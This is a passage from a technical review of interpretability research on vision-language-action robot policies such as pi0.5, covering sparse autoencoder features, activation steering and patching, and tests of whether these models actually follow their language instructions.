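$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j f_j.$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second penalises active features, so only a few features are active for any one input. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature adds to the activity, and a researcher can use that direction for steering.

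*RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for interpretability methods, notes that the features come without names. Researchers name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. The name can be too broad or wrong, so they need to test it on new inputs and by steering.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on $\pi_{0.5}$ and OpenVLA. For the language model inside $\pi_{0.5}$, each autoencoder had 2,048 features, the same as the layer's width. Instead of using a sparsity penalty, it kept the 100 largest feature values for each input and set the rest to zero. The researchers named each feature by watching the episodes in which it was most active. One feature became active whenever the robot grasped or put down an object. They caution on their project page that a feature is not guaranteed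 to match a single human concept.

Swann and colleagues could interpret 95 of 120 randomly sampled features, but many features were specific to a particular scene or episode. They hand-labelled 30 features as general or memorised and trained a classifier to sort the rest, using measures such as how many episodes activate a feature. At layer 5 of the LIBERO version of $\pi_{0.5}$, the classifier labelled only 32 of 2,044 features as general. A second classifier, trained on features from DROID, a larger and more varied collection of real-robot demonstrations, labelled 104 of 2,046 as general in a version fine-tuned on that dataset. Thirty examples give only weak support for the exact counts, and Swann and colleagues put more weight on the difference between datasets.

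They then steered two general features at layer 5 in simulation, testing each on three tasks and starting at the tenth step of an episode. One feature is normally active when the gripper is above an object it is about to grasp, and strengthening it made the robot hover over the target without picking it up. The other is normally active while the robot carries an object. Strengthening it made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, where it collided with the basket in one task.

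These edits changed the stage of the task but not its goal. The robot still hovered over the correct object or went to the correct destination, so information about the object and destination must have come from elsewhere in the network or from the scene. Steering memorised features had less predictable effects, such as pulling the arm in one direction or triggering what looked like a memorised movement.

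Swann and colleagues add the feature's direction to the original activity, which avoids the error introduced by replacing that activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction. When Grant and colleagues averaged $\pi_{0.5}$'s activity over its 50 action tokens before reconstructing it, task success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the reconstruction captured over 95% of the variance. The small remainder evidently contained something the robot needed, so an experiment that writes back an edited reconstruction should also test the robot with an unedited reconstruction.

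### Edits that change which object the robot picks

Fewer edits have changed a robot's choice of object, and these are the ones that bear on its goal. Buurmeijer and colleagues tested two such choices on a real robot, with 50 runs per method:

| Method | Banana, not metal fork, for a blender | Glass bowl, not plastic, for an oven |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited $\pi_{0.5}$ | 52% | 48% |
| Changed prompt | 40% | 62% |
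| Clamped neurons | 64% | 94% |
| Observer and controller | 100% | 100% |

The controller's advantage over the unedited robot is far too large to be chance. In the bowl task, it beats clamped neurons by only three runs out of 50, which could easily be chance ($p \approx 0.24$). Häon and colleagues' method, which they had tested on speed and height, can therefore also affect the choice of object.

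The unedited robot chose between the objects almost evenly, so the evidence about goals would be stronger if the instruction named the fork and the edit made the robot take the banana. The robot also counted as successful if it handled the chosen object, even if it did not complete the blender or oven task.

According to Grant and colleagues, Swann and colleagues also steered $\pi_{0.5}$'s choice of object on a real robot, using sparse autoencoder features and an empty prompt. This shows that a feature can determine the choice when there is no competing instruction. It does not show whether the same feature normally carries the choice from the instruction to the action, or whether it could override an instruction naming another object.

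### Joining two learned tasks

Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, edited activity at the instruction's word positions in $\pi_0$, which had learned the LIBERO tasks by imitation. For each task, Li ran the model on 20 demonstrations and averaged the activity at each word position, separately for every layer except the last. Li calls the result a text latent, $T$.

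A text latent contains enough information to select the task. When Li replaced the instruction with spaces, $\pi_0$ succeeded in 16% of 100 runs on LIBERO-Goal, where all the tasks share one scene. Adding the correct text latent raised this to 82%, compared with 95% for the normal instruction. On LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Spatial, the latent raised success from 28% to 94% and from 23% to 81%, respectively.

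Li then combined pairs of tasks. A robot that has learned to put cream cheese in a bowl and to put the bowl on a cabinet should have the skills to put cream cheese on the cabinet. *Simple Emergent Action Representations from Multi-Task Policy Training*, as its 2022 report describes, had blended task vectors in a reinforcement learning agent without language, for instance combining "run" and "jump" into running with jumps. Li's method instead moves from one task to the other during the episode. At step $i$, it changes the activity $h$ at the word positions to

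$$h' = h + (1 - 2\alpha)(T_1 - T_2), \qquad \alpha = \min(i/\lambda,\,1).$$

This is a simplified form of Li's formula, with $\lambda$ usually set to the average length of an episode. At the start, the edit adds the first task's text latent and subtracts the second's. It shrinks to zero halfway through, then grows in the opposite direction.

The edit raised success from 9% to 83% on 20 new task combinations, with ten runs each. It reached only 25% when a blank prompt replaced the new instruction. Editing a single layer was much less effective, though some early layers reached more than 20% on their own. Switching from one task's instruction to the other's partway through reached 69%, so most of the gain didn't require editing any activity. Both methods require someone to choose the two tasks and their order. The robot had learned the necessary movements but usually failed to combine them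 when given only the new instruction.

These edits redirect the robot to a location rather than to an object. In one test, Li put orange juice where the wine bottle had stood during training and moved the bottle to another spot within reach. Given the text latents and word embeddings for picking up the wine bottle, the robot took the orange juice. It succeeded in 85% of runs on four such tasks. When Li moved the target objects in LIBERO-Object to unfamiliar places and gave normal instructions, $\pi_0$ and three other VLAs failed every time because the arm still went to the old location.

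An edit that appears to replace "wine bottle" with "cream cheese" may therefore only replace one location with another. The same could be true of Buurmeijer and colleagues' banana and fork, if each usually lay in the same place when the researchers collected the data for their observer. Swapping the two objects after training the observer, without changing the edit, would show whether the robot follows the banana or goes to the banana's old position.

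## Whether the encoded instruction controls the action

Li's edits show that activity at the word positions can direct a robot, but not how much a robot normally relies on its instruction. The simplest test is to change the instruction, keep the scene the same and watch what the robot does. Grant and colleagues did this as part of a study of more than 420,000 episodes, nearly all simulated. They tested five VLAs trained by imitation, with 450 million to 7 billion parameters: $\pi_{0.5}$, OpenVLA-OFT (a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements), X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5.

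### Removing or changing the instruction

With an empty instruction, success rates changed as follows (normal → empty):

| Model | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 92.6% → 5.8% | 91.0% → 55.0% | 91.0% → 31.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98% → 12% | 92% → 58% | 100% → 96% |
| X-VLA | 94% → 10% | 98% → 48% | 100% → 60% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 97% → 0% | not tested | 93% → 70% |
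| SmolVLA | not tested | not tested | 89.2% → 0% |

The ten LIBERO-Goal tasks share one scene, so a competent robot that picked a task at random would succeed 10% of the time. The four models tested there scored between 0% and 12% without an instruction and above 90% with one. The instruction therefore controls the action in this suite. In LIBERO-Object, the task can be inferred from the scene, and OpenVLA-OFT did nearly as well without the instruction as with it.

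SmolVLA is the exception, since it never succeeded on LIBERO-Object without an instruction. This may not mean that it understands instructions better, because an empty instruction is also unfamiliar input, which alone can make a model fail. When a different SmolVLA, trained for the MetaWorld benchmark, was run without instructions, its success rate dropped only from 85% to 82% on easy tasks, and from 62% to 41% on hard ones.

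A wrong instruction is a stricter test than an empty one. When $\pi_{0.5}$ received another task's instruction in LIBERO-Goal, its success at the original task fell from 91.5% to zero, but in LIBERO-Spatial it still carried out the original task in 22 of 34 episodes. It also completed the task in 29 of 30 episodes when told not to do it. Adding "do not" leaves every word of the original instruction in place, so a model that uses the words only to recognise a familiar task would behave this way.

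Two robustness benchmarks led to harsher conclusions. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLAs under seven kinds of change. Rewording the instructions lowered success by 25 percentage points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven. The researchers then gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions, found a significant drop only on long tasks, and concluded that models tend to ignore language completely. That conclusion is too strong, because it conflicts with the 12% that Grant and colleagues measured for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Goal, and because a model without instructions cannot determine which of ten tasks to do in a shared scene.

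Their other test is more convincing. They changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce" in a scene that contained both items. Success dropped nearly to zero, and the robots tended to go for the original target.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behaviour on a task of putting salad dressing in a basket. The robot made almost the same movements when the instruction was "xxx". When the researchers removed the bottle, it grasped at the empty spot, and when they replaced it with a can of soup, the robot picked up the can. When they moved objects, OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ fell from over 90% success to zero, and $\pi_{0.5}$ reached at most 38% on any suite. But the salad dressing scene alone is enough to identify the task, so the "xxx" result is weak evidence about scenes that allow several tasks.

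Newer models do better on these benchmarks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2% success on the reworded instructions of LIBERO-Plus. But rewording doesn't change the task, so a robot that recognised the scene and ignored the instruction would also pass. Testing whether a robot follows the instruction requires instructions that change the correct behaviour.

### What the probes read

The models' internal activity nevertheless contains information about the instruction. In each of the five VLAs, a linear probe on the late layers identified the kind of prompt (such as a correct, empty or negated instruction, or one with the wrong object) with over 99% accuracy.

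A probe can easily recognise an empty prompt by its length and a negated one by the word "not", so recognising these prompts doesn't establish that the model's activity identifies the requested object. When Grant and colleagues probed $\pi_{0.5}$ for the goal itself, accuracy peaked at 76.4% in the vision-language model and 66.4% in the action expert.

They also tested whether readable goal information controls the action. In the expert's last layer, they found the 20 of 1,024 dimensions that best distinguished tasks and overwrote them with values from an episode of another task. The robot usually continued its original task, succeeding 100% of the time on three of the five task pairs and 67% on a fourth. When they overwrote all 1,024 dimensions, it failed completely on four of the five. The 20 dimensions may reflect a task selection that had already happened in earlier layers.

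### Injecting one task's activity into another

The study's main experiment applies activation patching throughout an episode. The researchers recorded the action expert's activity at every step $t$ of a successful episode of task A. They then ran task B, with its own scene and instruction, and at every step replaced the expert's activity with the activity recorded at the same step of A. In $\pi_{0.5}$ they did this for all 50 action tokens in the last two of the expert's 18 layers. If A's activity functions as an abstract goal, such as "pick up the cup", the robot should look for the cup in the new scene, but if it functions as a path, the robot should repeat the movements from A.

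To classify the result, they compared the injected robot's action $a_t$ with the actions from ordinary episodes of A and B:

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t, a_t^A) - \cos(a_t, a_t^B).$$

A positive value means the action is closer to A's. The override rate leaves out near-ties, where the two similarities differ by no more than $\tau = 0.05$:

$$\text{override rate} = \Pr\left[\Delta_t > \tau \;\middle|\; |\Delta_t| > \tau\right].$$

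The alternative is to count every step and ask only how often $\Delta_t > 0$. For some models the choice matters a great deal:

| Model | Override rate, ties excluded | Ties included | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0% |

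For X-VLA, 60% of steps were ties, so the 99.8% applies only to the other 40%. GR00T's 6.7% isn't directly comparable with its 57.0% because it comes from a different measure, based on the gripper's velocity. SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of 78.6% for edits to its action expert and 25.6% for edits to its vision-language model. The SmolVLA edits were also weaker, because they changed only the output of each layer's feed-forward part.

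Grant and colleagues conclude that the models contain motor programs tied to absolute positions in the workspace. For $\pi_{0.5}$, however, the experiment could hardly have come out any other way. After the last layer only the output step remains, and nothing about the scene enters there. Overwriting that layer therefore fixes the direction the expert predicts at every step from noise to movement. The researchers give the consequence themselves, in an appendix on the robot arm:

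$$x = a^A + (\epsilon^B - \epsilon^A),$$

where $x$ is the movement that comes out, $a^A$ is the recorded movement, and $\epsilon^A$ and $\epsilon^B$ are the random starting points in the two episodes. With the same starting noise, the output is exactly the recorded movement. A robot with perfect perception and perfect understanding of language would repeat A's path too.

The controls don't remove this problem. Injecting a random direction of equal size produced A-like behaviour only at chance level, but random activity in the last layer should produce random movement anyway. Mixing in A's activity at half strength still redirected 34 of 35 episodes, but the mixing happened in two successive layers. The second mix acted on activity that was already half A's, so A's share at the output was probably closer to three quarters.

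The researchers repeated the experiment on a real robot arm, using a $\pi_{0.5}$ model they had fine-tuned on seven tabletop tasks. Under an instruction to put a soft toy in a bowl, injecting activity from block stacking made the arm stack blocks in 26 of 26 trials. Injecting activity from the toy task under the block-stacking instruction worked in 18 of 26 trials, and most of the failures followed a missed grasp of the toy. Without injection, the arm never did the other task. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during recording, the arm under injection went to the recorded position in all 50 trials.

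A replay of recorded movements would do the same. The result without injection is more informative. Given the matching instruction, the arm reached for the object in its new place, so this version of $\pi_{0.5}$ could use vision to find its target. Better evidence for memorised positions, which are clearly a problem in LIBERO's fixed scenes, comes from experiments that move objects without altering the network's activity, such as those of Li and of Zhou and colleagues.

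### Restoring a missing goal

An experiment in an appendix gives more direct evidence on whether the encoded instruction controls the action. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with function words of the same total length, which removed the goal but kept every other token in its place. They then edited the vision-language side of each model and counted how often the robot completed one chosen task. Most tests used LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't reveal the task.

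They tried three kinds of edit. One replaced the activity at each word position with its average under the true instruction. Another added the average difference between the true instruction and the filler, separately for each position. The last averaged that difference over all positions and added the resulting direction everywhere. The table gives the best result for each model:

| Model | Filler only | True instruction | Best edit | Random edit | Edit for another task |
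|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 12/150 | 139/150 | 137/150 | 6/150 | 2/150 |
| SmolVLA | 0/50 | 46/50 | 44/50 | 0/150 | 1/150 |
| X-VLA | 2/90 | 86/90 | 50/90 | 3/90 | 0/90 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3/100 | 91/100 | 93/100 | 10/100 | 0/100 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6/30 | 30/30 | 8/30 | 6/30 | 0/30 |

The edit restored the goal in four of the five models, fully in three and partly in X-VLA. Random edits and edits for other tasks did not restore it, so the effect depends on the edit's content. The edit had little effect on OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate vision-language part.

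In $\pi_{0.5}$, the edits worked at layers 2 and 5 of the vision-language model. An earlier pilot at layers 9 and 13 had failed, even though the goal probe was most accurate at layer 13. The pilot may have failed because the action expert had already received the information it uses from earlier layers.

How well averaging a VLA's word positions into one goal vector works also depends on the model. A single averaged direction worked well in $\pi_{0.5}$, with 113 successes in 150 episodes, but never worked in SmolVLA. Averaging cut successes from 50 to 14 out of 90 in X-VLA and from 93 to 24 out of 100 in GR00T. A similarity matrix of averaged vectors for SmolVLA, X-VLA or GR00T would therefore leave out much of the information that selects the task.

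Each edit came from episodes in the same scene as the test, so it may have selected a familiar location rather than an object, as Li's edits did. Grant and colleagues also note that they supplied a goal where none was present and did not test whether the edit could override a competing instruction.

### Which words affect the action

Wulff and Cangelosi looked for the effects of particular words inside the action experts of $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7. Both models had learned by imitation and had been fine-tuned on LIBERO-10, the suite of long tasks. The researchers sampled 10,000 time steps from recorded demonstrations and altered the instructions in five ways:

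- **Synonym:** "mug" becomes "cup", or "put" becomes "place".
- **More general word:** "mug" becomes "drinking vessel".
- **Opposite direction:** "left" becomes "right".
- **Absent object:** a random object that appears in no LIBERO scene, such as a trombone, replaces each noun.
- **Empty instruction.**

For each sample, they ran the model with the original instruction and with the altered one. Their measure $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's training error, the squared difference between its predicted direction from noise to movement and the direction that leads to the demonstrated movement. Activation patching would put a layer's original activity back into the altered run and measure the change in $\mathcal{L}$, which takes a separate run for every layer and position. Attribution patching estimates all these changes at once from the gradient:

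$$\mathcal{L}(\text{patched}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{altered}) \approx \left(h_\ell^{\text{original}} - h_\ell^{\text{altered}}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_\ell^{\text{altered}}}.$$

The gradient is the slope of the error at the altered activity, and the formula treats this slope as constant between the altered and original activity. Computing the formula takes only two forward passes and one backward pass.

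The assumption can fail badly. Take a sigmoid gate whose input changes from −5 to 5. Its output rises from 0.007 to 0.993, but its slope at −5 is only 0.0066, so the linear estimate of the change is 0.07. Wulff and Cangelosi therefore checked some of the layers with true activation patching. The two methods agreed closely for GR00T, with a correlation of 0.946, but for $\pi_{0.5}$ the correlation was 0.089, which is indistinguishable from zero.

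In GR00T, reversing a direction word had some of the largest effects of any alteration, mostly in the early layers. Changing nouns mattered more than changing verbs, but the choice of new noun made little difference. Naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym.

In $\pi_{0.5}$, attribution patching also estimated the largest effects for direction words, and slightly larger effects for verbs than for nouns. But its estimates for direction words were wrong in both size and sign at four layers, where it predicted changes between 0.0002 and 0.0013 and activation patching found changes between −0.05 and −0.35. Direction words may well matter in $\pi_{0.5}$, but the attribution results are poor evidence for how much or where.

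The sizes of the effects are safer to interpret than their signs, which are confusing. By the formula, a negative value means that restoring the original activity reduced the error, as we would expect. But Wulff and Cangelosi explain negative values in the late layers as cases where the altered instruction happened to bring the model closer to the demonstration.

The scoring has a more basic limit because it compares every output with the original demonstration. The error rises if the model correctly turns right when the instruction changes from "left plate" to "right plate", but it also rises if the model turns the wrong way for no good reason. The large effect of direction words therefore shows that they influence the movement, but not that the model interprets them correctly. When the instruction names an absent object, no movement is correct. The models also only made predictions for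 recorded steps and never controlled a robot, so we don't know which of these effects would have changed the outcome of an episode.

### Close together but treated differently

Wulff and Cangelosi also measured how much each alteration changed the activity itself, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). In its linear form, CKA compares two similarity matrices over the same samples. Let $x_i$ be the activity for sample $i$ under the original instruction and $\bar x$ the average over all samples. The first matrix has the entries $K_{ij} = (x_i - \bar x)\cdot(x_j - \bar x)$, and the second, $L_{ij}$, uses the activity under the altered instructions. Then

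$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

This is the cosine similarity between the two matrices. It is 1 when one matrix is a multiple of the other.

For most alterations in GR00T, CKA fell roughly in proportion to severity, least for synonyms and most for empty instructions. The exception was direction words, which barely changed CKA despite their large effect on the output. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that "left" and "right" have similar embeddings because they occur in similar contexts, and that the action expert is very sensitive to the small difference between them. They saw no clear mismatch of this kind in $\pi_{0.5}$.

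Instructions whose representations are close together are therefore not necessarily treated alike. A researcher who looked only at GR00T's similarity structure would have judged reversing a direction to be a minor change. Larger differences in representation don't necessarily lead to larger differences in action either. Absent objects changed the representation more than synonyms did but had about the same effect on the output. Later layers can amplify one difference and discard another, as the gates in the Doom agent and IMAGINE can.

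It is less certain that the activity moved only a little. CKA subtracts the average within each condition, so it can't detect a shift that all samples share. If we add (6, −6, 0, 0) to each of the four toy goals from earlier, every goal moves by 8.5, more than the distance between any two of them, yet CKA remains exactly 1. Reversing "left" could shift many samples in much the same way, particularly because the researchers had to drop every instruction without a direction word, which leaves fewer distinct sentences. Reporting the average distance between each sample's original and altered activity would show whether the shift was small, or large but similar across samples.

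Either answer leads to the same practical advice for goal vectors. A similarity matrix can suggest which instructions the model might confuse, but finding out whether it confuses them requires swapping the instructions in a scene where they call for different actions.

### Making the instruction matter

A model can encode its instruction and still make little use of it. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to training data in which the images alone predict the movement. It describes the problem with the conditional mutual information $I(a;\ell \mid o)$, which is how much the instruction $\ell$ adds to what the observation $o$ already reveals about the action $a$. This quantity is zero if every image comes with only one task.

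To raise it, they add instructions the robot could have received at the same spot, along with suitable movements. Let $c$ be a simple command such as "turn left" that summarises a movement. If the movement depends on the instruction, and the command on the movement, then

$$I(a;\ell \mid o) \;\geq\; H(c \mid o) - H(c \mid \ell, o),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The bound grows when each image comes with many different commands and each instruction clearly implies one of them. With four equally common commands and unambiguous instructions, it is 2 bits. The argument assumes that more available information leads to better instruction following, which Glossop and colleagues acknowledge is a heuristic.

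In practice, a large vision-language model generates alternative instructions and matching simple commands from recorded images. A separate policy, trained to follow only simple commands, then generates the movements. Human judges rated only about 70% of the new labels as fully correct. Even so, imitation learning on the enlarged dataset roughly doubled success on real navigation tasks and on robot-arm tasks with distracting objects on the table. Without distractors, the arm did no better than one trained on the original data. The argument implies this result, because a robot doesn't need the instruction when the scene has only one plausible task.

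Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Lock-In*, studied how fine-tuning on narrow data damages instruction following. They fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ by imitation on 80 to 100 demonstrations of a single task, such as putting bread on a plate, and then asked for an apple or a carrot. They propose two remedies. The first adds a penalty during fine-tuning,

$$\lambda\,\lVert\theta_v - \theta_v^{\text{pre}}\rVert^2,$$

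that keeps the weights of the visual encoder, $\theta_v$, near their pretrained values. The second applies when the robot acts. At each step from noise to movement, the model predicts one direction for the new instruction, $v_{\text{new}}$, and another for the training instruction, $v_{\text{old}}$. The robot then follows

$$v = v_{\text{old}} + w\,(v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}}).$$

Setting $w=1$ gives the model's ordinary response to the new instruction, and a larger $w$ exaggerates the difference between the two.

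The researchers tested each version 20 times per task. Combining their results for three tasks with a new object or colour and three with a new location gives:

| Version | New object or colour | New location |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated difference only | 18/60 | 0/60 |
| Visual penalty only | 50/60 | 0/60 |
| Both | 55/60 | 38/60 |

Protecting the visual encoder accounted for most of the improvement on new objects. Grant and colleagues dispute that changes in the visual encoder cause such failures, because their probes could still identify the kind of prompt with over 99% accuracy. But their probes don't test whether the model can still find an apple in the image, so the two findings are compatible.

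The location results bear more directly on control. With the visual penalty alone, the robot never went to the left cup when it had practised only with the right one. Exaggerating the difference between the two predictions redirected it in most trials. This would be impossible if the predictions were identical, so the instruction had some influence on the movement, but too little to change where the arm went without the exaggeration.

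It is less clear that this weak signal meant "left". With only two cups, any push away from the practised cup helps, and any unfamiliar instruction might produce that push. Using an irrelevant sentence as the new instruction would test this. The method also requires someone to know which training instruction to push away from.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

All of these remedies train by imitation. Reinforcement learning could work better, since it can penalise a robot for choosing the wrong object. No study covered here compares a VLA's goal representations before and after reinforcement learning, so we can't say whether it reorganises them.

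Three recent studies partly address this question. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how reinforcement learning changes the action experts of robot policies that use flow matching. It finds that some of the changes encode task outcomes and relationships between tasks, but it doesn't test how the policies represent instructions. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) probes models at several points during reinforcement learning. Probe accuracy stayed about the same in the visual encoder but rose in the middle and final layers of the language model. However, those models are vision-language agents, not robot policies, and the probes tested perception. *VLA-Trace* compares training stages in VLAs, but only pretraining and imitation.

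The one comparison of behaviour comes from Fei and colleagues, whose tests included OpenVLA-OFT and RIPT-VLA, the same model trained further with reinforcement learning. On tasks with reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 81.5% of the time and RIPT-VLA 80.1%. The further training brought no visible benefit here, but there is little reason to expect one if the robot practises in scenes that already reveal the task.

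A proper test of whether reward makes a model use its instruction would continue training one imitation-trained VLA in two ways, with the same amount of practice. The first version would train on scenes that each allow several tasks, with only the instruction determining which task earns the reward. The second would train on scenes that are each always paired with the same task. If reward does make a model use its instruction, swapping instructions should change the first version's behaviour more than the second's. Repeating Grant and colleagues' edits on both versions would then show whether the goal representation had changed, or only how strongly the action expert responds to it.
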